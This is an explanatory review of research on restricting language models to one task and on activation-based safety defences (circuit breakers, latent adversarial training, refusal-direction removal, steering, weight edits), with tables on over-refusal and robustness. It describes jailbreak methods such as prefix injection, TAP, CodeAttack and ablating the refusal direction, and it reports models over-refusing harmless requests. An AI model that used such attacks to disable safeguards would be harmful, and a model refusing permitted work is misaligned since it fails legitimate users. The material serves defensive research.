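When developers add new kinds of harmful request to a safety dataset, they also change how closely it resembles harmless requests, so the effect of variety is hard to measure by itself. Researchers at IBM studied it more cleanly by training models to do one kind of task and refuse all others. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2026) call this scoping in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*. Both the accepted and the refused requests are ordinary, such as summarising an article or solving an arithmetic problem, so the model doesn't have to detect harmful intent.

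Companies want to restrict chatbots to one task because a shopping assistant, for example, will often give coding advice if a customer asks for it. The easiest method is to state the limit in the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before the conversation, but this is unreliable even with newer models. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested, in several languages, whether models refuse requests outside their assigned subject. It found that none did so dependably, although better prompting helped a good deal.

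### The design

Yunis and colleagues took most of their requests from Super-NaturalInstructions, a public collection of language tasks with instructions and correct answers. They sorted the tasks into kinds, including sentiment analysis (deciding whether a review is positive or negative), toxic language detection, summarisation, text completion, story composition, dialogue generation and program execution (working out the result of a function described in words). They used question answering, GSM8K mathematics problems and Alpaca's general requests mainly as tests.

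In each experiment the team trained the model to accept one or more kinds of request and refuse others, usually with 2,048 training requests on each side. They then tested it on all ten kinds. Its responses to the kinds missing from training show whether it learned to refuse anything off topic or only the kinds it had seen.

They compared six methods:

- **System prompt:** the operator tells the model to answer only requests about the accepted task and to reply "I cannot answer that" to everything else. The other five methods keep this prompt and add to it.
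- **Supervised fine-tuning:** the model learns the correct answers to accepted requests and the fixed refusal for the rest.
- **Preference training (DPO):** the model learns to prefer the correct answer to the refusal on accepted requests, and the refusal to the correct answer on the others.
- **Probe:** a small classifier uses the unmodified model's activations, averaged over the request at every layer, to decide whether the model should answer at all.
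- **Circuit breaker:** the method is that of Zou and colleagues, with off-topic requests in place of harmful text and accepted requests as the retain set.
- **Fine-tuning, then circuit breaker:** the team applies the two in sequence.

The team measured the harm to benign users by the share of acceptable requests that the model refused and by the quality of its answers. They scored quality by accuracy for sentiment analysis and toxic language detection, and by Rouge-L for the other tasks. Rouge-L measures how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the model's answer. It is crude because a correct answer in different words scores poorly.

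In an earlier version of the paper, *Reducing the Scope of Language Models with Circuit Breakers*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) counted refusals for most methods by looking for words such as "cannot" near the start of the reply. For circuit breakers, they also counted any reply in which a pattern repeated at least four times. When they asked a sentiment-analysis bot for a letter to one's younger self, the version with only a system prompt wrote the letter, while the circuit-broken one repeated "words" and "TV" over and over. In a check of 90 replies, the repetition rule missed one broken reply and raised no false alarms.

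### How variety changed the ranking

In their main experiment, Yunis and colleagues kept sentiment analysis as the accepted task and increased the number of kinds of request in the refusal examples. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Granite-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three open models from 2023 and 2024. With few kinds of refused request, circuit breakers did better than supervised fine-tuning, but fine-tuning improved greatly as the team added more. They conclude that fine-tuning works best when developers have varied refusal examples and that circuit breakers work well when they don't.

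The earlier version gives more detail for Mistral. When the refused examples were all of one kind, the circuit breaker and the combined method were the best at refusing unseen kinds of request. As variety grew, preference training and the probe caught up, the plain circuit breaker got worse, and the combined method performed about the same. The pattern was similar when program execution was the accepted task. With summarisation, preference training and the probe were already strong when the refused examples had little variety, while the combined method did well only with varied data.

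The team suspects that the circuit breaker's loss becomes harder to satisfy as the refused requests become more varied. It has to reroute the activations of every refused request, and those activations start in different directions for different tasks. Supervised fine-tuning has a simpler target because the reply to every off-topic request is the same sentence.

The decline may come partly from too little training on each kind of refused example rather than from a limit of the method. The total number of refused examples stayed at 2,048, so when there were six kinds, each had only about 340. The team also trained the circuit breaker for 128 steps, following default settings chosen in one experiment that accepted sentiment analysis and refused four other kinds of task.

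*Steering to Say No* (2026) found a similar advantage for acting on activations when data is scarce. It trained models that accept images to refuse questions outside a chosen subject, using 200 examples. Activation steering refused more out-of-scope questions than fine-tuning in 41 of 48 settings. The experiment concerned the number of examples rather than their variety, and fine-tuning might have caught up if given more examples.

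### What each method did to accepted requests

The team also tested whether a model could accept several kinds of task, this time only on Mistral. In one version, the model learned to accept the six kinds of classification and text-generation task and to refuse program execution and mathematics. It did not see question answering or Alpaca's general requests in training.

| Method | Score on accepted tasks (0 to 1) | Accepted requests refused (%) | Trained off-topic kinds refused (%) | Unseen off-topic kinds refused (%) |
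|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.25 | 10 | 70 | 42 |
| Circuit breaker | 0.25 | 10 | 100 | 79 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.46 | 1 | 95 | 28 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaker | 0.46 | 7 | 100 | 54 |
| Preference training | 0.21 | 1 | 100 | 54 |
| Probe | not scored | 19 | 100 | 91 |

The circuit breaker did not make the chatbot refuse more of the requests it should answer than it did with the system prompt alone. It did not reduce these refusals either, because the retain loss keeps the model's activations on those requests unchanged. If the original model refuses a tenth of the requests it should answer, the circuit-broken model will too.

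Supervised fine-tuning nearly eliminated those wrong refusals and almost doubled the score, but the model then refused 28% of unseen requests, down from 42% with the system prompt alone. Training on examples of what to refuse seems to have weakened the general instruction to refuse everything else. The probe caught 91% of unseen requests but wrongly refused almost a fifth of accepted ones.

The better choice for a developer depends on traffic. Suppose a service receives 1,000 legitimate requests and 100 off-topic requests of the unseen kinds each day. The circuit breaker would refuse about 100 legitimate requests and answer 21 off-topic ones. Supervised fine-tuning would refuse about 10 and answer 72. For a shopping assistant, where writing an occasional poem does little harm, fine-tuning is the better choice.

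In the other version, the model accepted program execution and mathematics and learned to refuse the six kinds of classification and text-generation request. The unseen kinds were the same as before.

| Method | Score on accepted tasks (0 to 1) | Accepted requests refused (%) | Trained off-topic kinds refused (%) | Unseen off-topic kinds refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 0.15 | 16 | 33 | 28 |
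| Circuit breaker | 0.14 | 16 | 100 | 96 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0 | 99 | 52 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breaker | 0.27 | 26 | 100 | 64 |
| Preference training | 0.23 | 1 | 100 | 78 |
| Probe | not scored | 4 | 100 | 93 |

Supervised fine-tuning refused more unseen requests here than in the first version. It trained on six kinds of refused request instead of two, so the result fits the claim that it benefits from variety. But the circuit breaker also improved, from 79% to 96%, and remained far ahead. The accepted tasks differ between the two versions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of variety as the main experiment does. The results do show that fine-tuning's advantage with varied data doesn't hold for every choice of tasks.

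These averages hide large differences between tasks. The system prompt's 16% refusal rate is an average over only two accepted tasks, with a reported spread of 22 points. If that spread is a standard deviation, the model refused almost none of one task and nearly a third of the other. The second was probably program execution, which the model often refused when given the system prompt, according to the earlier version.

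Combining fine-tuning with a circuit breaker made the model refuse 26% of accepted requests, the highest rate in this table. With fine-tuning alone, it refused none. Yunis and colleagues call the result surprising and warn that the combination can fail when either method does. The score is also puzzling, because it didn't fall even though the model refused a quarter of the requests. The team may have scored only the requests that the model answered, or the repetition rule may have counted some correct answers as refusals, since a program's output can itself be repetitive.

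### How well the restrictions survive attack

The results so far come from plain requests. The earlier version of the paper also reports tests in which an attacker tried to get Mistral to ignore its restrictions by editing the request, but could not change the operator's system prompt. Sentiment analysis was the accepted task, and training included six kinds of refused request. The table gives the percentage of off-topic requests that Mistral still refused, as the arithmetic mean of the team's results for each kind.

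| Attack | Trained kinds: system prompt | Trained kinds: circuit breaker | Unseen kinds: system prompt | Unseen kinds: circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second system prompt that permits the off-topic task | 29 | 52 | 29 | 40 |
| A worked example of the off-topic task | 10 | 13 | 2 | 4 |
| An earlier exchange on the accepted task | 31 | 50 | 81 | 85 |
| "Sure, here's a response to your request:" after the request | 23 | 47 | 41 | 56 |

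The circuit breaker helped against every attack, but not much against the worked example. An automated attack called TAP, in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request until it works, defeated both methods completely, though the team could test it on only ten requests per kind. Supervised fine-tuning did far worse against the second system prompt, refusing fewer than 2% of requests of both trained and unseen kinds. The probe was the most effective defence against TAP on this task, but it tended to refuse requests it should have accepted.

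This helps explain why the two versions of the paper give different advice. The 2024 version describes supervised fine-tuning as quite poor at refusing irrelevant requests and favours circuit breakers. The 2026 version recommends fine-tuning or a probe as the default, especially where varied data is available, but still reports that circuit breakers resist attacks better. A company that only wants to keep ordinary customers on topic can follow the later advice. The attack results matter more for a safety defence, which people will try to defeat.

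The earlier version also reports that no method came close to perfect, and that the results look quite different from the large safety gains Zou and colleagues reported. The team suggests that separating one ordinary task from all others may be harder than separating safe prompts from unsafe ones. However, Zou and colleagues mostly tested plainly harmful requests against ordinary conversation, which are much easier to separate than harmful requests and boundary-safe prompts.

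### Which parts of the prompt each method changes

To see why the methods behave so differently, Yunis and colleagues compared the activations of each trained Mistral model with those of the original. They computed the cosine similarity between the two models' activations for every prompt token at every layer, then averaged over many prompts.

Supervised fine-tuning and preference training changed the activations only at the end of the prompt, mainly in the deeper layers. The circuit breaker changed them throughout the prompt on the kinds of request it was trained on. On kinds it had not seen in training, its effect was much smaller, though still larger than that of supervised fine-tuning or preference training. The combined method changed the activations across the whole prompt, with a further strong change at the end.

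The model starts to compose its reply at the end of the prompt, so a small change there is enough to make it say "I cannot answer that". But its processing of the request remains largely intact up to that point, and text that an attacker adds may prevent the late change. Circuit breaking leaves much less to recover, which Yunis and colleagues offer as a possible reason why it resists attack better. This is a correlation across a few methods, so it doesn't prove that the breadth of the change causes the robustness.

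The smaller change on unseen kinds of request is also consistent with the attack results, where the model with circuit breakers refused only 40% of unseen requests after a second system prompt. Circuit breakers can make a model refuse tasks it wasn't trained to refuse, but the effect weakens as the tasks become less like the training data.

### Sensitivity to settings and dataset size

Circuit breakers were much harder to tune than the other methods. On Llama-3.1-8B the results depended heavily on which layers the rerouting loss was applied to, and on Granite they varied widely with small changes in the number of training steps. The weight α on the losses also affected the results. Different models may represent a task at different layers, which would explain why the best layers vary, but the team found the dependence on step count strange. Fine-tuning and preference training did not show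 this sensitivity.

More data didn't reliably help either. Most methods worked with as few as 128 examples. Preference training improved steadily as the dataset grew, while the circuit breaker's refusal rates rose and fell, at least with sentiment analysis as the accepted task. The team again suspects that this is because it is difficult to turn many different activations at once. They found a similar problem with the rank of the LoRA adapters, which sets how complex a change the added matrices can make. Preference training generally improved with higher rank, whereas circuit breakers worked best at an intermediate rank.

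These findings make it harder to trust published comparisons of how much defences harm benign users. The team tried seven learning rates and five step counts on one combination of accepted and refused tasks, so a circuit breaker's results on other combinations partly reflect how well its settings carried over. *HARC* found the same problem in safety training, where the Llama settings failed on Qwen. A badly tuned circuit breaker may also do more damage to accepted requests than a well-tuned one would.

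The sensitivity also makes more work for developers who update their defences often. With preference training, they can usually expect more examples to improve the model, but with a circuit breaker they may have to search again for the right layers, step count and loss weights, then repeat the tests on harmless requests, for every update.

### From topics to harmful intent

Circuit breakers are more resistant to attack, need careful tuning and preserve the original model's mistakes. All three findings should also hold when circuit breakers are used for safety, because they follow from how the method works, and other work on safety defences has already found signs of each. It is less certain that the variety of refusal examples will have the same effect. Adding multi-turn attacks to the dataset made Lu and colleagues' circuit breaker much more robust, even though the dataset became more varied.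 The multi-turn attacks had the same sorts of harmful goal as the single-turn ones, so the activations for the two may have been more alike than those for story writing and arithmetic.

A model can learn which requests to refuse more easily when it is restricted to one task than when it must detect harmful intent. A request for a summary usually differs from a mathematics problem in its subject, layout and instructions, and any of these is enough to separate them. But two people may ask almost the same question, one with harmful intent and one without.

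The team came closest to testing a difficult boundary when it had the chatbot accept only one task of a given kind, such as summarising news but not other texts. All the trained methods refused the neighbouring tasks well if the training data included them. If it didn't, the probe and the methods using circuit breakers did best. Only the probe refused any requests it should have accepted, and only for summarisation. These results are encouraging, but each task has its own instructions and source of texts, so a model can still tell neighbouring tasks apart by their form. In safety training, form is often misleading, so the training data needs harmless requests that look like harmful ones.

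Yunis and colleagues point out that a scoped model should refuse nearly everything and accept only a small set of tasks, whereas a general assistant should answer nearly everything. The developer of a scoped model can therefore supply examples of everything it must answer, but no retain set for a general assistant can include every legitimate request.

The circuit-broken Mistral, trained to refuse only program execution and mathematics, refused 79% of question-answering and general requests, compared with 42% under the system prompt alone. The operator had asked for these refusals in the system prompt, so they were a success in scoping. In a general assistant with a safety circuit breaker, a similar spread of refusals to harmless subjects that the retain set doesn't cover would be over-refusal.

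## Training against perturbed activations and steering at run time

A circuit breaker disrupts the activations a model produces on a fixed collection of harmful text, so its protection and its side effects both depend on that collection. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead searches for small changes to the activations that would make the model misbehave, and trains the model to stay safe despite them. Activation steering changes the activations while the model runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Developers can add or remove it in minutes, but applying it to every request makes models refuse a large share of harmless ones.

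### The two steps of latent adversarial training

Jailbreaks work by moving a model's activations into a state in which it complies. Developers can't list every wording that does this, but they can look for the activations directly. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave each training example three parts: a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful reply. If a is the model's activation on the request and δ is a change to it, training alternates between

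attack step: choose δ to minimise loss(harmful reply, given a + δ), with the length of δ at most ε

training step: change the weights to minimise loss(refusal, given a + δ)

The attack step searches for the change δ to the model's activations that best elicits the harmful reply, and the training step teaches the model to refuse anyway. The search takes small steps that make the harmful reply more likely, and shrinks δ whenever it becomes longer than ε. For example, if activations had only two numbers and a request produced (3, 4), an ε of 1 would let the search reach (3.6, 4.8), which is 1 away, but not (6, 8), which is 5 away.

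The team changed only the activations on the user's request, at four layers spaced through the model, with a separate limit for each layer. To protect ordinary use on Llama-3-8B, they also penalised the model when its word probabilities on UltraChat conversations differed from the original model's.

The limit ε probably also affects the cost to benign users. A harmless question about poisons may produce activations close to those of a harmful one. If ε is large enough for the search to reach activations near the harmless question's, the model learns to refuse that question too. UltraChat contains few such questions, so the penalty would do little to prevent this. Sheshadri and colleagues chose ε by trying several values and found that the results also depended on the dataset and the layers.

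### The cost of latent adversarial training

The table gives their results on Llama-3-8B. The version with LAT also includes refusal training and a similar attack on the model's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. The last column is the mean over plain requests and five attacks.

| Defence | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (0 to 1) | Benign requests answered (%) | Mean attack success (%) |
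|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 0.839 | 100.0 | 19.6 |
| Refusal training | 63.9 | 0.836 | 100.0 | 6.0 |
| Refusal training with LAT | 61.3 | 0.829 | 99.8 | 1.8 |

LAT made the model much harder to attack than refusal training alone did, but lowered its MMLU score by 2.5 points. It seemed to cause almost no over-refusal, though the test was too easy to show much. GPT-4 had written the benign requests in the style of the harmful ones, and the undefended model answered all of them. Llama-2-7B answered 97.6% of them before any defence, 93.6% after refusal training and 96.2% with LAT. The difference between the two defences is within the variation between training runs.

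*Beyond Surface Alignment* tested a LAT version of Llama-3-8B again in 2025 and found a larger loss of capability. MMLU fell by 1.9 points, close to the original estimate, but the GSM8K mathematics score fell from 75.4 to 60.4. Sheshadri and colleagues couldn't have detected this loss because their jailbreak experiments didn't include GSM8K. Refusal training lowered the GSM8K score by only 4.9 points. LAT did better than refusal training in open conversation, scoring 6.52 on MT-Bench compared with 6.27 for refusal training and 6.89 for the undefended model.

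The same table gives a circuit breaker on Llama-3-8B a far worse GSM8K score of 42.8, and the researchers attribute this to nonsense output. But this score and the MMLU score beside it are probably copying errors, because both match the Mistral circuit breaker's scores to two decimal places. Zou and colleagues and Lu and colleagues both found that circuit breaking hardly changed Llama's performance in mathematics.

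### The refusal direction

LAT has to search for a new perturbation for every training example. A cheaper approach relies on a finding by Arditi and colleagues in 2024 that a single direction in the activations largely controls whether a chat model refuses. To calculate it, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless prompts through the model, average the activations of each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

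refusal direction r = mean activation on harmful prompts − mean activation on harmless prompts

Suppose the harmful mean is (5, 3) and the harmless mean is (1, 0). Then their difference, r, is (4, 3), which has length 5, and scaling it to length 1 gives (0.8, 0.6). The calculation gives one candidate direction for each combination of layer and position. Researchers test each candidate by adding it, which should make the model refuse harmless prompts, and by removing it, which should make the model answer harmful ones. They keep the candidate that does best across the two tests.

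To remove the direction, they subtract the part of an activation that points along it. For an activation of (6, 2), that part has length 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 6, so the result is (6, 2) − 6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.2, −1.6), which is at right angles to r. In tests reported in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Llama-3-8B complied with 2.4% of plain harmful requests normally and with 92.5% after the direction was removed. An attacker needs access to the model's internals to remove the direction, but the researchers also found that ordinary jailbreak prompts make activations point less along it.

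The direction contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including differences in subject, so any defence that relies on it is likely to affect boundary-safe prompts.

### Training with the direction removed

*Beyond Surface Alignment* introduced DeepRefusal, which fine-tunes a model to refuse while the refusal direction is removed from some of its activations. At each step, the method selects each layer with probability p, then each token within a selected layer with probability p, and removes the direction there. With the recommended p of 0.5, this affects about a quarter of the activations. The model has to learn other ways to refuse, which should make its safety less dependent on one easily disabled direction.

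Some training examples also place the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal, so the model learns to stop after it has started to comply. The training data contains 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 ordinary conversations and 500 prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench to limit over-refusal.

The researchers compared DeepRefusal with refusal training and with augmented refusal training, which uses the same harmful openings but doesn't remove the refusal direction. Both used the same training data as DeepRefusal. The researchers also tested circuit breakers, LAT on Llama-3, and continuous adversarial training (CAT), which perturbs the input embeddings, on Llama-2. To measure over-refusal, they sampled 100 prompts from XSTest and 100 from OR-Bench, separate from those in the training data, and had a language model judge the replies. Gibberish and off-topic replies counted as refusals,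 but an answer that followed an initial objection did not.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B (%) | Llama-2-7B (%) | Mistral-7B (%) | Gemma-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 39.5 | 51.0 | 33.0 | 20.0 |
| Augmented refusal training | 20.0 | 43.0 | 36.0 | 28.5 |
| Circuit breaker | 16.5 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 16.5 |
| LAT (Llama-3) or CAT (Llama-2) | 28.5 | 17.5 | not tested | not tested |
| DeepRefusal | 29.0 | 21.5 | 8.5 | 30.5 |

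With 200 prompts, a rate near 30% has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. On Llama-3, LAT and DeepRefusal are therefore indistinguishable, as are the circuit breaker and augmented refusal training. Refusal training is clearly worse than all four. The table has no undefended models, so these rates don't show how many refusals of harmless prompts each defence added. Röttger and colleagues found that Llama-2 refused many harmless prompts before anyone added a defence, so some of its 51.0% probably comes from the original model.

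### Why refusal training looks worst on the Llama models

Refusal training had the highest over-refusal rate only on the two Llama models. The augmented version had a slightly higher rate on Mistral, and both the augmented version and DeepRefusal had higher rates on Gemma. The Gemma results contradict a general claim that training on refusals harms benign users most.

On Llama, the cause may be that plain refusal training mainly changes the first few words of a reply. Refusal then depends on the prompt alone, and harmless prompts that sound suspicious look much like harmful ones. Augmented training also shows the model harmful answers that have already begun, which gives it a clearer sign of harm. This could explain why adding these answers cut Llama-3's rate from 39.5% to 20.0%. But the same change raised the rates on Mistral and Gemma, so the explanation is incomplete.

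The circuit breaker also had advantages that have little to do with acting on activations. Its standard retain set contains XSTest, the source of half the test prompts, so it may have trained on some of them. The researchers instead suggest that circuit breakers partly replace refusing with disrupting harmful answers. That may well lower the count of ordinary refusals, but disrupted answers to harmless prompts would still count against the circuit breaker under this scoring.

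On Llama-3 the refusal-trained model refused more benign requests than the circuit breaker and was easier to attack under every attack tested, so the extra refusals brought no gain in robustness. On Llama-2 refusal training did make the model more robust. CodeAttack, which hides a harmful request in a programming task, succeeded 0.4% of the time against refusal training and 42.1% against the circuit breaker, so the circuit breaker's low benign refusal rate of 17.0% there partly reflects a weaker defence. The same is true of DeepRefusal's 8.5% rate on Mistral, where CodeAttack succeeded 73.5% of the time.

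The researchers also varied p on Llama-3 while keeping the model, data and other settings the same. This measures the side effects of removing the direction more directly.

| Probability p | Harmless prompts refused (%) | CodeAttack success (%) | GCG success (%) | Success after removing the direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 | 77.7 |
| 0.1 | 22.0 | 14.0 | 34.0 | 79.7 |
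| 0.3 | 23.5 | 0.8 | 22.0 | 73.5 |
| 0.5 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 49.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Each increase in p up to 0.5 made the model much harder to attack and raised over-refusal by a few points. Beyond that, over-refusal rose by 21 points and attack success rates could hardly fall further, so a developer who chose p = 1 for robustness alone would inconvenience benign users for very little extra safety. A developer who wasn't worried about attackers with access to the weights could stop at 0.3, where CodeAttack almost always failed, although GCG still succeeded in about a fifth of cases.

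DeepRefusal left MMLU scores within a point of the original on all four models, but MT-Bench scores fell from 6.89 to 5.94 on Llama-3 and from 6.55 to 5.65 on Mistral. Refusal training lowered MT-Bench less on Llama-3 (to 6.27) but more on Mistral (to 5.33), and the circuit breaker lowered it least on both (to 6.79 and 6.30). The researchers describe the loss of capability as minimal, which fits the MMLU results better than the MT-Bench results.

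### Steering every request towards refusal

Developers can also use the refusal direction without any training. They add a multiple of it to the activations as the model runs:

steered activation = a + α × (refusal direction scaled to length 1)

Here α sets the strength. With the earlier numbers, steering the average harmless activation (1, 0) with α = 5 gives (1, 0) + 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (5, 3), which is exactly the average harmful activation. Steering this strongly makes the average harmless request look harmful to the later layers, so we should expect a high rate of over-refusal.

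A variant that is meant to be more precise uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable idea, so that amplifying a refusal feature changes nothing else. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 24,576 features on the sixth layer of Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They identified the features that were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail, and picked the one that most consistently raised refusals of other harmful prompts. They fixed this feature at 10 or 12 on every request.

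| | None | System prompt | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildGuard prompts refused (%) | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Crescendo attack success (%) | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| Harmless WildGuard prompts refused (%) | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused (%) | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| MMLU (%) | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K (%) | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

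At the higher setting, the model lost more than half its mathematics score, and its MMLU score fell most of the way to the 25% that guessing would give. O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on these tests, so the scores fell because the model had become worse at answering the questions. They suggest that the feature is entangled with abilities unrelated to refusal. A system prompt asking the model to consider safety defended better against Crescendo's multi-turn attacks than either setting and left the model's abilities intact, though it caused more refusals on XSTest.

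These results are from 2024, and newer methods reportedly do better. Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *REINS*, argue that amplifying refusal is not enough when the features that support a harmful answer remain active. For each prompt, their method lets the unmodified model start an answer and finds the features that contribute most to it. It then runs the model again with those features set to zero and adds refusal features during the opening tokens of the reply. They excluded candidate refusal features that were just as active in ordinary or harmful answers.

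Ding and colleagues report that REINS largely preserved scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two harder tests of knowledge and reasoning, and that a version that acts only on risky prompts preserved them even better. They also found that some earlier feature-steering methods had appeared safe only because the model's output collapsed. They tested Qwen3.5-2B-Base and Qwen3.5-4B-Base, which have no chat or safety training, so the side effects may differ in a finished assistant that already refuses. The extra pass also slows each steered reply.

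### Steering only when a detector fires

Gated steering does not affect most requests. A detector, usually a linear classifier on the activations, scores each prompt once, and the system steers only if the score exceeds a threshold. Other prompts get the same reply as they would from the original model.

In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) applied the same steering with and without the gate, against three kinds of jailbreak, to measure how much the gate helps. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, which carries information through a text in a running memory instead of the attention mechanism that most language models use.

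| Defence | Prefix injection success (%) | Role-play success (%) | Fictional framing success (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0 | 81.5 | 87.0 | 12.0 |
| Steering on every request | 5.0 | 30.0 | 16.5 | 86.0 |
| Steering on flagged requests | 5.0 | 30.0 | 16.5 | 12.0 |

The two versions were exactly equal in robustness, which is rare, and the gate removed the entire 74-point penalty. The detector did not fire on any of the 100 harmless XSTest-style prompts. It also never fired on MMLU or TruthfulQA questions, so the scores on those tests couldn't change.

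Finding no errors in 100 prompts rules out error rates much above 3% with the usual 95% confidence, but not lower ones. If the detector wrongly flagged 3% of such prompts, the chance of seeing no errors in 100 would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5%. At that rate, a service that received 10,000 such prompts a day would wrongly refuse about 300 of them.

A bigger weakness of the first test is that it used the same kind of prompts the detector was trained on. When Bosco and Srinivasan used the hard subset of OR-Bench, the detector flagged 21% of the harmless prompts, and over-refusal rose from 32.5% without a defence to 46.3% with the gate. The reported rates all fit a sample of 80 prompts, with 17 flagged, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain, but it is still far above the 3% limit that the first test suggests.

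Jailbreak wording caused a similar error. A detector trained only on plain prompts fired on 78% of harmless requests inside a jailbreak template, because it had learned to recognise the template. After the researchers added harmless requests in such templates to its training data, it fired on none of them. The fix worked on most of the other models, but on Zamba2-7B, a hybrid of two architectures, one version of the detector still fired on every harmless request in a template. Detectors, like refusal training and circuit breakers, therefore need training examples that are harmless but resemble harmful requests.

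The steering itself added nothing to the defence. Bosco and Srinivasan compared it with a system that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same detector fires. Attack success was the same, and over-refusal on the hard OR-Bench prompts was 47.5% instead of 46.3%, a difference of about one prompt. They present the gate as evidence about where refusal is located in a model and do not claim that it is a better defence. Gated steering affects benign users essentially only through the classifier's false positives, which developers can reduce by improving its training data or raising its threshold, without changing the model.

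The threshold also limits safety, since an attacker who gets a prompt past the detector reaches the undefended model. On one model, optimising an attack against the whole system raised the attack's success rate from 3.7% to 15.3%.

Steering strength needs care even with a perfect detector. When Bosco and Srinivasan raised it above the best value, the model produced repetitive nonsense. Their keyword check counted this as neither a refusal nor harmless, so the apparent over-refusal rate fell and the apparent attack success rate rose, although the model had become useless. They therefore discarded the results from those settings.

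### Editing the weights for one category of harm

Steering requires extra code in the system that serves the model. Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, edit the weights instead, so the model can be served without that code. They make a separate edit for each of five categories: crime, hate, health, legal and sexual content. The health and legal categories cover requests for unqualified medical or legal advice, so a "harmful" prompt can be an ordinary person's question that the operator has decided not to answer.

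The procedure starts by locating the weights that matter for refusal. The team runs the model on each harmful prompt twice, once followed by the opening of a refusal and once by the opening of a compliant answer. An attribution method then estimates how much each output channel in the model's feed-forward layers (the parts that process each token separately) contributes to the difference. The top 15% or 20% of these channels, less than 5% of all the weights, become the editable set. The team fine-tunes one copy of the model to refuse and another to comply, changing only those weights, and adds the difference to the original:

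edited weights = original weights + α × (weights of refusing copy − weights of complying copy)

The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a required format.

| Edit | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts refused, before → after (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 to 1.4 | not applicable | 63.1 | 84.4 | 73.9 |
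| Crime | 2.6 | 42.2 → 83.6 | 64.1 | 83.2 | 73.0 |
| Hate | 1.0 | 61.8 → 83.6 | 63.2 | 84.3 | 74.3 |
| Health | 10.8 | 12.2 → 51.4 | 62.3 | 83.6 | 68.9 |
| Legal | 6.2 | 4.4 → 42.6 | 63.5 | 84.0 | 68.9 |
| Sexual | 7.2 | 8.4 → 63.8 | 62.3 | 83.8 | 65.4 |

Refusals of harmless prompts barely changed with the crime and hate edits, but rose about ninefold with the health edit, which still missed almost half of the prompts it was meant to catch. Kasliwal and colleagues attribute this to the base model, which separates acceptable from unacceptable requests less clearly in health and law than in crime. MMLU stayed within a point of the original, so a developer who checked only MMLU would conclude that all five edits were harmless. IFEval fell by 5 points with the health and legal edits and by 8.5 points with the sexual content edit. On Gemma-3-4B, IFEval fell by less than a point in every category.

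The team had also chosen α to give the strongest edit that kept refusals of harmless requests below 10%, or below 15% for health and legal topics. The low rates are therefore partly a result of how α was chosen, and a weak edit would show up as fewer refusals of harmful requests. All results come from a single training run.

With always-on steering, the six Llama and Gemma models did much worse, refusing between 22.2% and 68.0% of harmless prompts. Restricting the edit to the selected weights also helped for some categories but not others. For crime, Llama-3.1-8B refused 83.6% of harmful prompts and 2.6% of harmless ones with the selection, compared with 86.0% and 15.4% after an edit to the same kind of weights without it. For sexual content, the unselected edit led to fewer refusals of harmless prompts (3.8% against 7.2%) at the same harmful refusal rate.

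Gated steering gave inconsistent results in this comparison. On crime prompts it did as well as the weight edit on Llama-3.1-8B, refusing 81.8% of harmful prompts and 1.8% of harmless ones. On the smaller Llama-3.2-1B it refused 48.6% of harmless prompts, the same rate as always-on steering, so its detector probably fired on every prompt. Bosco and Srinivasan tried the same gated method on Falcon-Mamba, where it usually produced broken text when it fired. Good results from a gate on one model are therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

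The edits also affected prompts well outside the category they targeted. After the crime edit, Llama-3.1-8B refused all the legal prompts in SORRY-Bench, up from 65%. The sets of weights selected for different categories overlap heavily, which would explain this spread. An operator who wanted to block only help with crime would also get refusals of legal questions, and the harmless prompts in these tests may include too few legal questions to show how many legitimate ones the model now refuses.

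### Steering away from refusal

If adding the refusal direction causes over-refusal, developers might hope to fix it by steering the opposite way. Goyal and Daumé tested this in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and five ways of computing the direction. They learned the directions from 256 examples and included harmful prompts with refusals, so that steering would preserve appropriate refusals.

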